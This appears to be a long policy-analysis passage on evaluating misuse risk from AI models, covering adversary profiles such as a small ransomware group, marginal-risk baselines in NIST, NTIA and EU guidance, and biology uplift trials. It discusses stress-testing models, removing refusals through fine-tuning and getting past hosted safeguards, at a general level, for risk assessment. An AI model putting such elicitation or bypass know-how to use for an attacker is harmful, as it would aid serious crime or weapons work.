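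Zhang's taxonomy is harder to apply to open-weight models because it scores each actor separately, and someone in the lowest tier of technical sophistication could download a model that an expert has altered. For these models, it makes more sense to assess which altered versions an actor could obtain than whether the actor could make one. The actor's other five scores stay the same. A novice with an altered model still has no laboratory and may not have the hardware to run a very large model.

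The argument about access is convincing, but Tse and colleagues do not estimate how many people in the lowest tier would use an altered model to cause serious harm.

### A worked profile: a small ransomware group

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One of Zhang's examples, a group of five criminals who want quick money, fits this crime well. In the institute's four-part format, its profile might look like this:

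1. **Actor:** five people under an informal leader, with rented infrastructure, commercial attack tools and between $50,000 and $1 million. They can build software around an AI model but know little about their targets, and they want results within a week.
2. **Tasks:** choose a victim, get into its network, take control of important systems, lock the data and collect payment.
3. **Where the model helps:** mainly with researching the victim and explaining technical details that the group does not understand. It adds less where the group's existing tools already work.
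4. **Harm:** ransom payments, lost business and, if the victim is a hospital, danger to patients.

For this group, Zhang recommends testing whether the model speeds up research on a target and reduces the expertise an attack requires. The test should run over several sessions, since the members would work together for days.

Now suppose the five criminals are experienced hackers. They can already answer most questions on a knowledge test, so the test would be a poor measure of the risk they pose. The greater concern is that the model could let them attack many more victims with the same staff, which the institute calls automation. The relevant test would measure how much of an attack the model can carry out with little supervision in a simulated network.

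The budget in a profile affects the size of the test. Zhang places the campaigns of Conti, a large ransomware gang, in the $1 million to $10 million budget tier. The UK AI Security Institute found that models succeed at more cyber tasks when testers pay for more computation per task. If the profile describes a gang like Conti, a test that allows a model five attempts may miss what the gang could achieve by paying for a hundred attempts.

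If a group trying to misuse a model has six months, a one-day exercise is a poor guide to what it could do. Participants may spend much of the day getting used to the test environment, and they have no time to learn from failures. If the group can also alter the model's weights, testers need to examine altered versions as well as the original.

The profile also determines how reliable a model must be to help an attacker. The institute pointed out that an attacker can sometimes try repeatedly in private, so a model that succeeds occasionally is good enough. Against a closely monitored target, the first mistake may expose the attack, so the model would have to be reliable. The same average score could therefore be alarming for one profile and reassuring for another.

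### How the descriptions fail

When developers do not state which adversary they assumed, readers can easily misinterpret the results. Two companies may appear to measure the same risk when one assumes novices and the other assumes experts. A company could also wait until it has seen the results and then choose an adversary whom the model hardly helps. Zhang recommends fixing the adversary profile before the test, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial.

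A detailed description of an adversary is of limited use if the testers have much less time, money or expertise than that adversary. The institute advised developers to account for this gap when interpreting results. Developers can also compensate by giving testers extra access to the model, dividing a difficult task into parts, or setting a substitute task that is no harder than the real one. How much to compensate depends on the adversary's profile, so a label such as "well-resourced" is of little help to testers.

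Profiles also go out of date. The institute asked developers to plan from the start how they would add new ones, and to compare past risk assessments with what happened after proxy models came out. That comparison is only possible if the original assessment was specific enough to be proved wrong. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur. Developers could make their threat profiles similarly falsifiable.

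Tse and colleagues want developers to re-test the affected parts of a model after a material change to its training, architecture, tools or form of release. This works for changes that the developer makes or can see. After an open release, however, other people can connect the model to better tools without the developer knowing, and an actor the developer dismissed as too unskilled may become a serious threat. Before releasing the model, the developer therefore has to consider what tools that actor might have a year or two later.

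## Choosing a baseline: what risk the model adds

Most of the people in a threat profile could already do some harm with search engines, textbooks, older software and the many other AI models now available. Marginal risk is the risk that the new model adds. To estimate it, a developer has to choose a baseline, meaning the situation it compares the model with, and this choice can change the estimate more than any test result does.

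### What NIST and NTIA mean by marginal risk

In AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute limited its guidance to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". Under Practice 1.3, the step on risk assessment, developers consider which tools the actors in each threat profile already have, including existing models, and estimate the new model's risk relative to those tools. The institute noted that a new model might let actors cause harm on a larger scale, more often, at lower cost or more effectively. A model can therefore add risk without making anything new possible, for example by cutting the cost of a phishing campaign by nine-tenths so that more criminals can afford to run one.

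NTIA had a different question to answer, about open weights as a class. It defined marginal risks and benefits as those that widely available weights introduce beyond what closed models or other technologies bring. To count, a risk has to meet three conditions:

1. It is greater when the weights are public than when they are not.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller AI models or for other technologies, such as search engines.
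3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

NTIA considered the third condition most relevant to policies that would restrict releases, which come too late for weights already public.

The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A closed model that is far better at hacking than its predecessors adds a lot of risk under the institute's definition. Under NTIA's, none of that risk is marginal unless publishing the weights would increase it. Because NTIA requires all three conditions, even a model that far surpasses a search engine adds no marginal risk if an equally capable model is already public. However, NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

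### Six steps for a full comparison

NTIA cited a position paper from February 2024 that had set out the idea for open models in detail. Its 25 authors came mostly from universities, though some worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, borrowed from threat modelling in computer security and proposed six steps:

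1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish which defences exist, both technical and legal.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Defences appear twice because they can cancel out a new capability. A model that writes convincing phishing emails adds less risk if the filters that catch human-written ones also catch the model's.

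Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that the six could still be right, but that none was enough by itself to demonstrate added risk. By the same logic, an incomplete study cannot demonstrate that added risk is absent.

They also worked through two cases themselves. The first was the automated search for software vulnerabilities, where they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers had used tools for this long before language models, defenders could use the same tools on systems they knew better, and the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models.

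The second case was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. This was already a serious problem, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models made it considerably worse because people could tune them to depict a particular person, non-experts could use the tuned versions, and many ran on a laptop or phone. A new model can therefore add substantial risk even when the existing risk is high.

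The vulnerability finding is less certain now. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, described AI agents that find previously unknown software flaws and called the balance between offensive and defensive uses uncertain. Estimates of marginal risk should therefore state when they were made.

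The idea spread quickly. In May 2024, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant et al.), a report of a meeting at Columbia University, included the six steps. NTIA's report followed in July, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote marginal risk into its second draft in January 2025. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues recommended comparing models with a baseline as part of the analysis before an open release, but noted that most evaluations still do not do this systematically.

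### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. There are 200 people who would like to carry out a certain attack. Without the model, 5% of them try each year, and 2% of those ten attempts succeed, which makes 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years. Once the model is available, 6% try and 5% of those twelve attempts succeed, which makes 0.6 successes a year. The model therefore adds 0.4 successes a year.

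If N people want to attack, a share *a* of them try, and a share *s* of attempts succeed, the added risk is N × (a₁s₁ − a₀s₀), where subscript 0 marks the baseline and 1 marks the world with the model. Multiplying this by the average harm per successful attack gives the expected added harm.

Most of the increase here comes from the higher success rate. If the model had only encouraged more people to try, 12 attempts at the old 2% rate would have produced 0.24 successes. If it had only raised the success rate, ten attempts at 5% would have produced 0.5. Capability tests can help estimate the success rate, but not the number of people who try.

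The starting figure of 0.2 also depends on a baseline. If it describes a world with web search but no AI models, other baselines might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| What attackers have without the new model | Successes a year without it | Successes a year with it | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and other offline sources | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Web search | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
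| Closed models with fairly good safeguards | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| An equally capable open-weight model | 0.6 | 0.6 | Near zero |

The model is the same in every row, but a developer who wants a reassuring number would pick the last row, and a critic might pick the first.

The last figure is "near zero" rather than zero because two equally capable models are not perfect substitutes. The new one may run on cheaper hardware, or it may perform differently on the harmful task even if its average test scores match. If hosting sites have removed the older model, a second release makes the capability easy to find again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such removals as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though not to motivated ones.

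### Matching the baseline to the people and the release

For a release decision, the most useful baseline is whatever the people in the threat profile would use if the developer didn't release the model. An impatient novice might use a search engine and a chatbot that refuses the worst requests, while a skilled programmer would download an existing model and remove its refusals. The same release can therefore help the novice a lot but the programmer hardly at all.

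Closed models are hard to use as a baseline because their safeguards sometimes fail. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that a closed release is inherently safer, and wanted assessors to examine how well its defences work. The more easily misusers can get past a hosted model's refusals, the higher the baseline and the less risk publishing a similar model's weights adds. The company that runs the service can usually judge this best, while a rival planning an open release may have to guess.

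The comparison should also test the models under the same conditions. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do through fine-tuning. Developers should assess existing open-weight models the same way, since people can alter those too. If a developer compares its new model with refusals intact to an older model with refusals removed, it will understate the risk the new model adds.

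### The case for the marginal test

Withholding a model protects nobody if the local library offers the same facts, and people who would have used the model for something good lose out. Kapoor and colleagues noted that open language models could produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but that much the same information was on the internet. Researchers who ignore what is already available can draw quite different conclusions from the same test than those who account for it. NTIA wanted to avoid restricting open weights more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

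NTIA reported that public commenters generally agreed with the marginal-risk approach. They included Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla, but also CDT and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, so support went well beyond companies with open models to promote. Some of those companies drew conclusions from it that served their own interests. GitHub, for example, told NTIA that the evidence on marginal risk did not justify government restrictions.

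Business groups then pressed NIST to adopt the test. In its comments on the first draft of AI 800-1, the AI Alliance objected that NIST told developers to add safeguards without considering marginal risk or weighing benefits. It asked for guidelines that were "practical and proportionate" and consistent with NTIA's. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) similarly asked for the standard to be set "against human legacy systems". In the second draft, NIST adopted much of what they asked for.

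The Alliance's comment quotes NTIA's argument against unduly strict rules but ends the quotation just before the warning about equally unsafe systems. It also cites milder advice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that evaluators should consider marginal risk "in many cases." Neither source supports treating low marginal risk as sufficient reason to release a model.

The central argument for using marginal risk is still hard to fault when applied to a single decision, because a developer choosing whether to publish can change only what happens afterward, and marginal risk describes that change.

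### Why baselines are hard to establish

NTIA adopted the marginal-risk test, but its *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* calls quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict a model's performance perfectly. An assessor has to compare what would happen with the release and without it, and only one of the two will happen. Research on models already released can help establish a baseline, but assessors cannot use it to measure in advance what the next model will add.

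An estimate of added risk can be too uncertain to settle whether a model should be released. In the worked example, 12 attempts a year at a 5% success rate produced an added risk of 0.4 over web search. If the true success rate could be from 2% to 8%, the added risk is between 0.04 and 0.76. With a range that wide, the outcome depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Most releases will pass if critics must show that a release adds substantial risk, but many will fail if developers must show that it does not.

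NTIA suggested watching leading closed models for early warnings, because open-weight models are likely to develop similar abilities within months or years. This is sensible, but it is in some tension with using closed models as a baseline. If a closed model became good at planning cyber-attacks, a government monitor would treat that as a warning, but a developer about to publish a similar model could take it as evidence that the release adds little risk.

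### How small additions accumulate

The main objection to the marginal test is that small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose the invented attackers still make ten attempts a year and start with a 2% success rate, or 0.2 successes a year. Five companies then release models one after another, and each model raises the success rate by one percentage point. Each company measures against the success rate just before its own release and correctly reports that its model adds only 0.1 successes a year. After the fifth release, the success rate is 7%, or 0.7 successes a year, up from 0.2.

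If every company had refused to release any model that added more than 0.15, all five models would still have passed. A single model that made the whole jump would have added 0.5 and failed, even though the public would have ended up facing the same danger.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same objection in general terms: each release may add an amount of risk that seems acceptable, while the total grows substantially over the years. The report warns that risk can accumulate this way, but doesn't establish how far real-world risk has risen. Kapoor and colleagues included defences in their steps because these may improve between releases and bring the success rate back down, though nothing guarantees that defenders will keep up. The report also puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so both baselines soon change.

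One way to address this is to use a fixed baseline. If all five companies had to compare their models with the original 2%, the fifth would report an increase of 0.5 successes a year, which would make the cumulative rise visible. But the fifth company would appear responsible for the whole increase, although withholding its model would prevent only 0.1 successes a year. The Chamber of Commerce probably did not want this result, but its comparison with human legacy systems would also work as a fixed baseline if regulators applied it consistently.

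**Cumulative review** keeps the moving baseline but adds a regular check on the total increase in risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release. In the example, the companies might notice after the third release that yearly successes had risen from 0.2 to 0.5, and allow smaller increases from then on. It's unclear who would do this when the releases come from five competitors. A government institute that tests models from all of them would be better placed to do it than any one company.

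Another part of the same framework makes the drift harder to stop. Tse and colleagues match the amount of scrutiny to a model's distance from the closed frontier:

- **Above the frontier:** the most intensive evaluation before release, outside audits and continuous monitoring afterwards.
- **Level with it:** standardised evaluation and shared safety guidance.
- **Well below it:** simplified evaluation and self-governance by industry and the open-source community.

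This focuses assessment on the models with the newest capabilities, but the frontier keeps moving. A model that would have needed an outside audit one year could qualify for a light assessment two years later with the same abilities. It could also be the most capable model available to download, if all the models ahead of it are closed.

Absolute limits stop the accepted level of risk from rising with each release, whatever other models are available. Tse and colleagues keep "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, alongside their marginal analysis, and would suspend the release of any model that crosses one. *Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes releasing open weights in tiers. It would base decisions on demonstrated safety and contextual risk instead of "ideology or precedent", and a comparison with existing open-weight models relies on precedent.

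With a limit of 0.5 successes a year, the first three companies in the example could publish and the fourth could not. The fourth would have reason to complain, because its model adds no more risk than each of the others did, and theirs remain in circulation. If a competitor elsewhere ignores the limit, the fourth company's restraint may also achieve nothing. These are real drawbacks, but a limit on the total is the only one of the three replies that stops a sixth or seventh small increase in risk.

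Developers can report both the added risk and the total. To find that the fifth model adds 0.1, they already have to estimate the total risk without it (0.6) and with it (0.7). Publishing only the difference leaves out the total, which would show readers how risk is changing across the series.

### The EU's comparison with a model already judged safe

The EU Code of Practice also allows comparisons between models, but with a stricter baseline. Signatories must still find each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, acceptable. The comparison mainly exempts them from some checks. For the risk in question, a signatory with a "similarly safe or safer model" does not have to give independent evaluators free access to it after release (Samwald and colleagues). According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, signatories must also arrange an external evaluation unless the model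 is already proven comparably safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

A signatory that claims this relief must show in its report to the EU's AI Office that the older model meets the criteria for a "safe reference model" and that the new one is similarly safe or safer. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, the exemption from outside testing requires a reference model that has already been shown to comply with the Code. Under the Code, a company cannot justify a dangerous model by comparing it with a competitor's dangerous model, as it could under a purely marginal test, where the baseline is whatever already exists.

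According to the wiki entry, similarity also depends partly on comparable benchmark results. This could be misleading when a company compares an open-weight model with one it hosts, because the two may score the same even though only the hosted one has filters and monitoring. The Code separately requires safeguards to suit the release method, which should prevent this mistake if the signatory does not treat the benchmark scores as decisive.

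The Code's security exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one works like the marginal test, since a thief would presumably gain little by stealing such a model. But the Code doesn't tie its comparison of the models' capabilities to a particular risk. Read literally, it would let a company leave a model poorly protected because a stronger one is available for download, even if the company's own model is better at virology. Each more capable open-weight release also extends the exemption to more closed models.

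## Testing harmful capabilities, with biology as the main case

After a developer has decided which people it is worried about and what they could do without the model, it has to find out what the model can do. This is particularly hard in biology because nobody can safely attempt the real task. Much of the skill involved is also manual, so a model that can answer every textbook question correctly may still be little help to someone who can't keep a cell culture alive.

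### Cheap tests before expensive ones

In AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended starting with automated or otherwise inexpensive tests, which can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model cannot answer basic questions about growing cells, it is very unlikely to guide a novice through a project that depends on them, and the developer can stop there. If the model does well, or the result is unclear, the developer moves on to slower and more precise tests. The institute also recommended testing during training, after training, and once the model is part of a product.

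A poor score on a cheap question-and-answer test is fairly good evidence that the model lacks the capability, as long as the testers tried hard to elicit it. A high score shows only that the developer needs to test further, since answering questions is easier than doing the practical work.

This sequence saves money when models fail the early tests, but frontier models mostly pass them. In January 2025 the institute already thought that tests simpler than the misuse task were often of limited use in biology, because leading models matched human experts on them. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, reached the ceiling of many of the company's tests, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the model's system card (the developer's published report on its testing). A cheap early test may still be enough for a small developer with a weak model, but a frontier developer will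 mostly have to pay for the expensive tests as well.

High scores can also mislead if the test questions were in the training data, because the model may be repeating answers it has seen. The institute asked developers to keep test data separate from training data and to measure any overlap.

### How a test is built

Appendix C of the draft lists design choices, including the test environment. The simplest test is a fixed question with a scored answer, and testers can add tools such as a code interpreter or the software biologists use. They can also let the model run commands on a computer, exchange messages with a person, or direct physical work in a laboratory. If laboratory work costs too much, a virtual-reality simulation can replace it.

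Testers also have to decide how to grade the result. Comparing answers with a key is quick and consistent, but it only works for questions with one right answer. An expert with a rubric can judge whether instructions are precise enough to be useful to an attacker. An AI grader can do this more cheaply, but with more errors. In an interactive test, testers can check what happened, for example whether the program ran or the cells survived. This kind of grade is the hardest to dispute, because fluent but wrong advice fails the test.

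Evaluators can test a model alone or working with a person. Testing it alone suits many cyber tasks, which a model could carry out by itself. In biology, a person usually does the physical work, and evaluators may have no clear way to separate that person's contribution from the model's. If they can't separate them, testing the two together is the only direct measure.

The institute also distinguished absolute conclusions from relative ones. A test that closely resembles the misuse can support a claim about the real world, such as that novices can complete a certain procedure with the model's help. A looser test supports only a comparison with another model or with human experts. For example, if a model scores 80% on a biology quiz on which an older model scored 50%, the difference is informative, but the 80% is not the probability that an attack would succeed.

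Which conclusion is justified depends largely on how the test task relates to the real misuse task. The institute listed five possible relations:

| Relation to the misuse task | Example | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system | A direct claim about misuse |
| Safe proxy | Making a harmless biological agent that takes the same skills as a dangerous one | Nearly the same claim, if the skills really are the same |
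| Subtask | Novices carry out one difficult part of a longer procedure | Failure suggests that the whole task would fail; success leaves the other parts open |
| Similar capabilities | Observing how biologists use the model in ordinary research | A rough estimate, which gets worse as the resemblance weakens |
| Simpler task | A general science quiz | Failure is reassuring; success means little |

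For dangerous biological agents, the institute mildly encouraged developers to use safe proxies instead of close matches, saying that organisations "typically find it valuable" to do so. *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's comments on the draft, asked NIST to recommend outright that developers not run close-match tests with such agents. The center warned that the work could cause an accident and that the records could become a guide for misusers. It also feared that developers would feel pressure to prove in a laboratory that an alarming answer was dangerous. The center's case seems hard to answer, since the institute itself thought that safe proxies could provide comparable insights.

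### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. The institute asked testers to adjust the prompts, build software around the model and fine-tune it. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, because someone more persistent could still find the capabilities that testers missed.

Testers who use weak prompts and tools can greatly underestimate a model's ability on a task with many parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has six parts and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the whole project about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). If better prompts and tools raise its success rate on each part to 90%, it completes the project about 53% of the time, more than four times as often.

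In pilot studies by the US and UK AI safety institutes, models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run code and use standard biology software. Searchable reference documents or more computing time per answer can also improve performance. Users keep discovering such improvements after release, so the institute suggested that developers forecast how far performance might rise as tools improve.

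Refusals can also distort capability tests, because a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge. The test therefore needs a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, so that the developer doesn't unintentionally measure the safeguards instead.

The institute's advice to allow for the gap between testers and attackers also applies to elicitation, but the institute gave no method for calculating the allowance, and there may be no such method. A low score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how hard the testers tried.

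### Question sets, assistant tasks and expert judgement

Automated question sets are the cheapest of the four kinds of biology test that the institute described. They usually need hundreds or thousands of questions to cover the field. Zhang describes two well-known sets. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on research skills such as interpreting figures, and the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions by specialists on practical laboratory know-how. When a question has four options, random guessing is right about 25% of the time, and a capable model can do better by eliminating implausible answers. The institute advised test writers to make the wrong options plausible and to check a sample of questions in open-ended form.

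Question sets are good for ranking models because every model gets the same questions, but they are becoming less able to distinguish between the best ones. Zhang reports that by August 2025 the best models were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on a test of hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting. Question sets also cannot show whether a novice would know what to ask or would notice a wrong answer.

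Assistant tasks require the model to produce something a person could act on, from a short answer to a full plan for a long procedure. Graders score the response for accuracy, completeness and feasibility, often with partial credit. These tasks are closer to how people use models, but a plan that scores well can still fail in the laboratory. The institute suggested comparing the grades with the results of uplift studies to see whether the grades predict success.

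Expert assessment relies more on personal judgement. Specialists grade the model's answers or question it freely while posing as someone with bad intentions. They may find dangers that no question set covers, but the findings depend on which experts take part and what resources they have. According to Zhang, the emerging view in Anthropic's expert testing of Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model speeds up research but does not produce truly new insights. A different panel might have disagreed. Experts may also overrate a model's value to a beginner, because they can correct its mistakes without much thought.

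Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. Participants may do a single task on a computer, plan a whole operation on paper, or work in a laboratory. The institute thought these studies generally gave more reliable evidence about real-world ability than expert opinion did, but they are also the easiest to get wrong. It wanted researchers to recruit enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, choose people whose expertise matched the threat profile, and give them as much time as the attacker would have. It also told researchers to look closely at the best performers, because a few people who succeed can matter more than a modest average.

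Zhang describes an uplift study from March 2026 in which novices answered biosecurity questions. Those with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with only a search engine. The effect is large, but the participants worked only at computers, so the study did not test whether they could do laboratory work.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied the question in a real laboratory. Earlier published studies of hands-on work had been brief or had involved ten people at most. This study ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience.

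The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together represented the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were safe, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that no task built on the product of another. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

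The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it, and five without.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Growing cells, participants who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) |
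| A typical task, estimated from all five | not applicable | not applicable | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The interval in the first row matters more than the ratio, because the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. The result therefore does not show that AI made no difference.

The secondary results lean towards some benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and on average finished growing cells about six days sooner. The difference in the cell task is statistically significant only among participants who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for testing several outcomes, so the difference could be due to chance. The last row comes from a statistical model they fitted after seeing the results. It gives an 86% probability that AI helps with a typical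 task of this kind, and suggests the benefit is probably less than 2.6-fold.

Four of the tasks were split into 22 smaller stages, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. People with AI started more tasks and got further before they got stuck. Eight weeks was too short to show whether they would eventually have finished more often.

Participants who used the models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph would often be the easiest way to ask what had gone wrong. People who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. On a task that involved assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong answers that the novices had trouble improving on.

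All participants had received four hours of training in using AI, so the trial measured what lightly trained beginners got out of these models. Better-trained beginners might have got more. The models in the March 2026 study were from much the same generation, so newer AI can't explain why there was a fourfold gain in that study and no clear gain in this trial. The most likely reason is that handling cells is harder to learn from text than facts are, though the studies also differed in their participants and tasks.

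### What a trial of this size could have found

Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. The actual rates were near 5%, so the trial had far less power than planned, meaning it was less likely to detect a real effect.

A standard formula shows how much less. Let *p₀* be the completion rate without AI, *p₁* the rate with it, and *p̄* the average of the two. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

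n = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*) + *p₁*(1 − *p₁*))]² / (*p₁* − *p₀*)²

people. If 5% succeed unaided and 20% succeed with AI, *p̄* is 12.5% and the formula gives (0.917 + 0.383)² / 0.0225, or about 75. That is almost exactly the size of the groups in the trial. Hong and colleagues used a slightly different test, which leads to nearly the same answer. So the trial could reliably detect a fourfold rise in completion, but not much less. To detect a doubling, from 5% to 10%, they would have needed about 435 people in each group.

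Their own calculation supports this. Starting from the 6.6% in the internet group, they estimated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A doubling would be important for a harm that could kill thousands of people, and this trial would probably have missed it.

A laboratory study on this scale is already expensive, and adding groups without adding participants makes small effects harder to detect. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggested adding groups that use versions of the model with different safeguards, to find out which safeguards reduce the risk. That would fill a gap, but if Hong and colleagues had split their 153 participants into three groups of 51, they would have had 80% power only to detect a rise from 5% to about 25%. Measuring how far each person gets, instead of only counting who finishes,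 is a cheaper way to learn more from the same people.

The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it involved only novices, so it offers little guidance about trained scientists or state programmes. Above all, it tested the models of mid-2025, apart from two released during its last weeks, and developers have replaced those models several times since. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate even for the models they tested, and the results are not grounds for clearing a model released at the end of 2026.

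### Comparing with a proxy model

Few developers can afford a trial like this for every release. The institute offered a cheaper option, which is to compare the new model with a proxy model whose risks people already understand. If researchers have studied the proxy in a laboratory, the developer may only need to run both models on the same question sets.

If the proxy turned out to give little help, a model that scores well below it on relevant questions probably gives little help too. The institute's own example is less convincing. Model A has provided "sufficient uplift" in laboratory studies, model B scores significantly lower on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, and the developer concludes that B's risk is manageable. But B could be weaker than A and still be dangerous. The developer would also need to know how much weaker than A a model must be to be safe, and a question set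 can't show that.

Anthropic regularly compares its models with its most capable one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not exceed the abilities of the company's most capable model. Anthropic said much the same of Claude Sonnet 5 and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop biological or chemical weapons. Such comparisons are a reasonable way to avoid repeating costly work on weaker models, but any error in assessing the strongest model carries over to the judgements that depend on it.

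Other developers could use the trial by Hong and colleagues as a reference point. If a developer's new model did no better than the trial's mid-2025 models on the same biology questions, the developer could argue that its effect on novices is probably modest too. The trial's wide intervals would apply to that conclusion as well. Fewer and fewer developers can make this argument, because even the best open-weight models have probably overtaken the models in the trial.

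### Why it is hard to rule a capability out

The machine-learning professor David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as Zhang reports. This is a little too strong as a general claim, since a model that fails every easy test is probably not much use to an attacker, but it is close to true for frontier models. They pass the easy tests, which doesn't establish whether they would help an attacker in practice, and the more expensive tests are too small or too artificial to settle that.

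Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers uplift trials, expert testing, long virology tasks and several question sets. After these tests, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help to require the stricter safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, so it applied them. This was a sensible response to an unclear result, because the company could act without first proving that the danger existed.

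Anthropic (2026) then tested Claude Opus 4.6 for dangerous capabilities, as its own Responsible Scaling Policy required. The company had perhaps the most to gain from being able to say that its models had passed, but it warned that February that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime" (quoted in Zhang).

Later in the year, Anthropic still judged that its models had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its current policy, CB-1 covers help with existing weapons and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2 in its July 2026 system card. In September it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 too, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

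These judgements do not show that the February warning was mistaken. Opus 4.6 was the last major model before Anthropic began to apply a new version of its policy, which, according to *Section 2*, puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes an updated threshold for novel weapons. The company called its decision that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 much less clear than its decisions about earlier models, and it thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. When Anthropic now says that a model is below the threshold, it is giving an opinion based on mixed evidence.

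Novel weapons are especially difficult to test for, because there may be no existing baseline and no safe experiment. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that the greatest danger of new designs comes from specialised biology models, which non-experts find hard to use. It therefore wanted developers to test how much a general-purpose model helps people operate the specialised ones. The institute had mentioned specialised models only briefly, as tools that testers might connect to a general-purpose model.

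In its comments on the first draft, SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, asked the institute to acknowledge the limits of measuring misuse risk and to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. It worried that unrealistic expectations could expose companies to legal risk. The institute did not use that label in the second draft, but it added that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with current science and told developers to take the immaturity of the methods into account.

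SIIA was right that the testing methods are immature, but that is as much a reason to distrust a reassuring result as an alarming one. For biology, the institute advised using several kinds of test, erring on the side of caution when they disagree, and taking particular care not to conclude wrongly that a capability is absent. A developer that cited immaturity only when a result was alarming would be doing the opposite of what the institute advised.

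The institute asked developers to compare test results with evidence from actual use, which can help where tests fall short. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. This suggests that people with expertise think a model is worth trying, which a trial with undergraduates could not have shown, but it does not show how much the model helped them.

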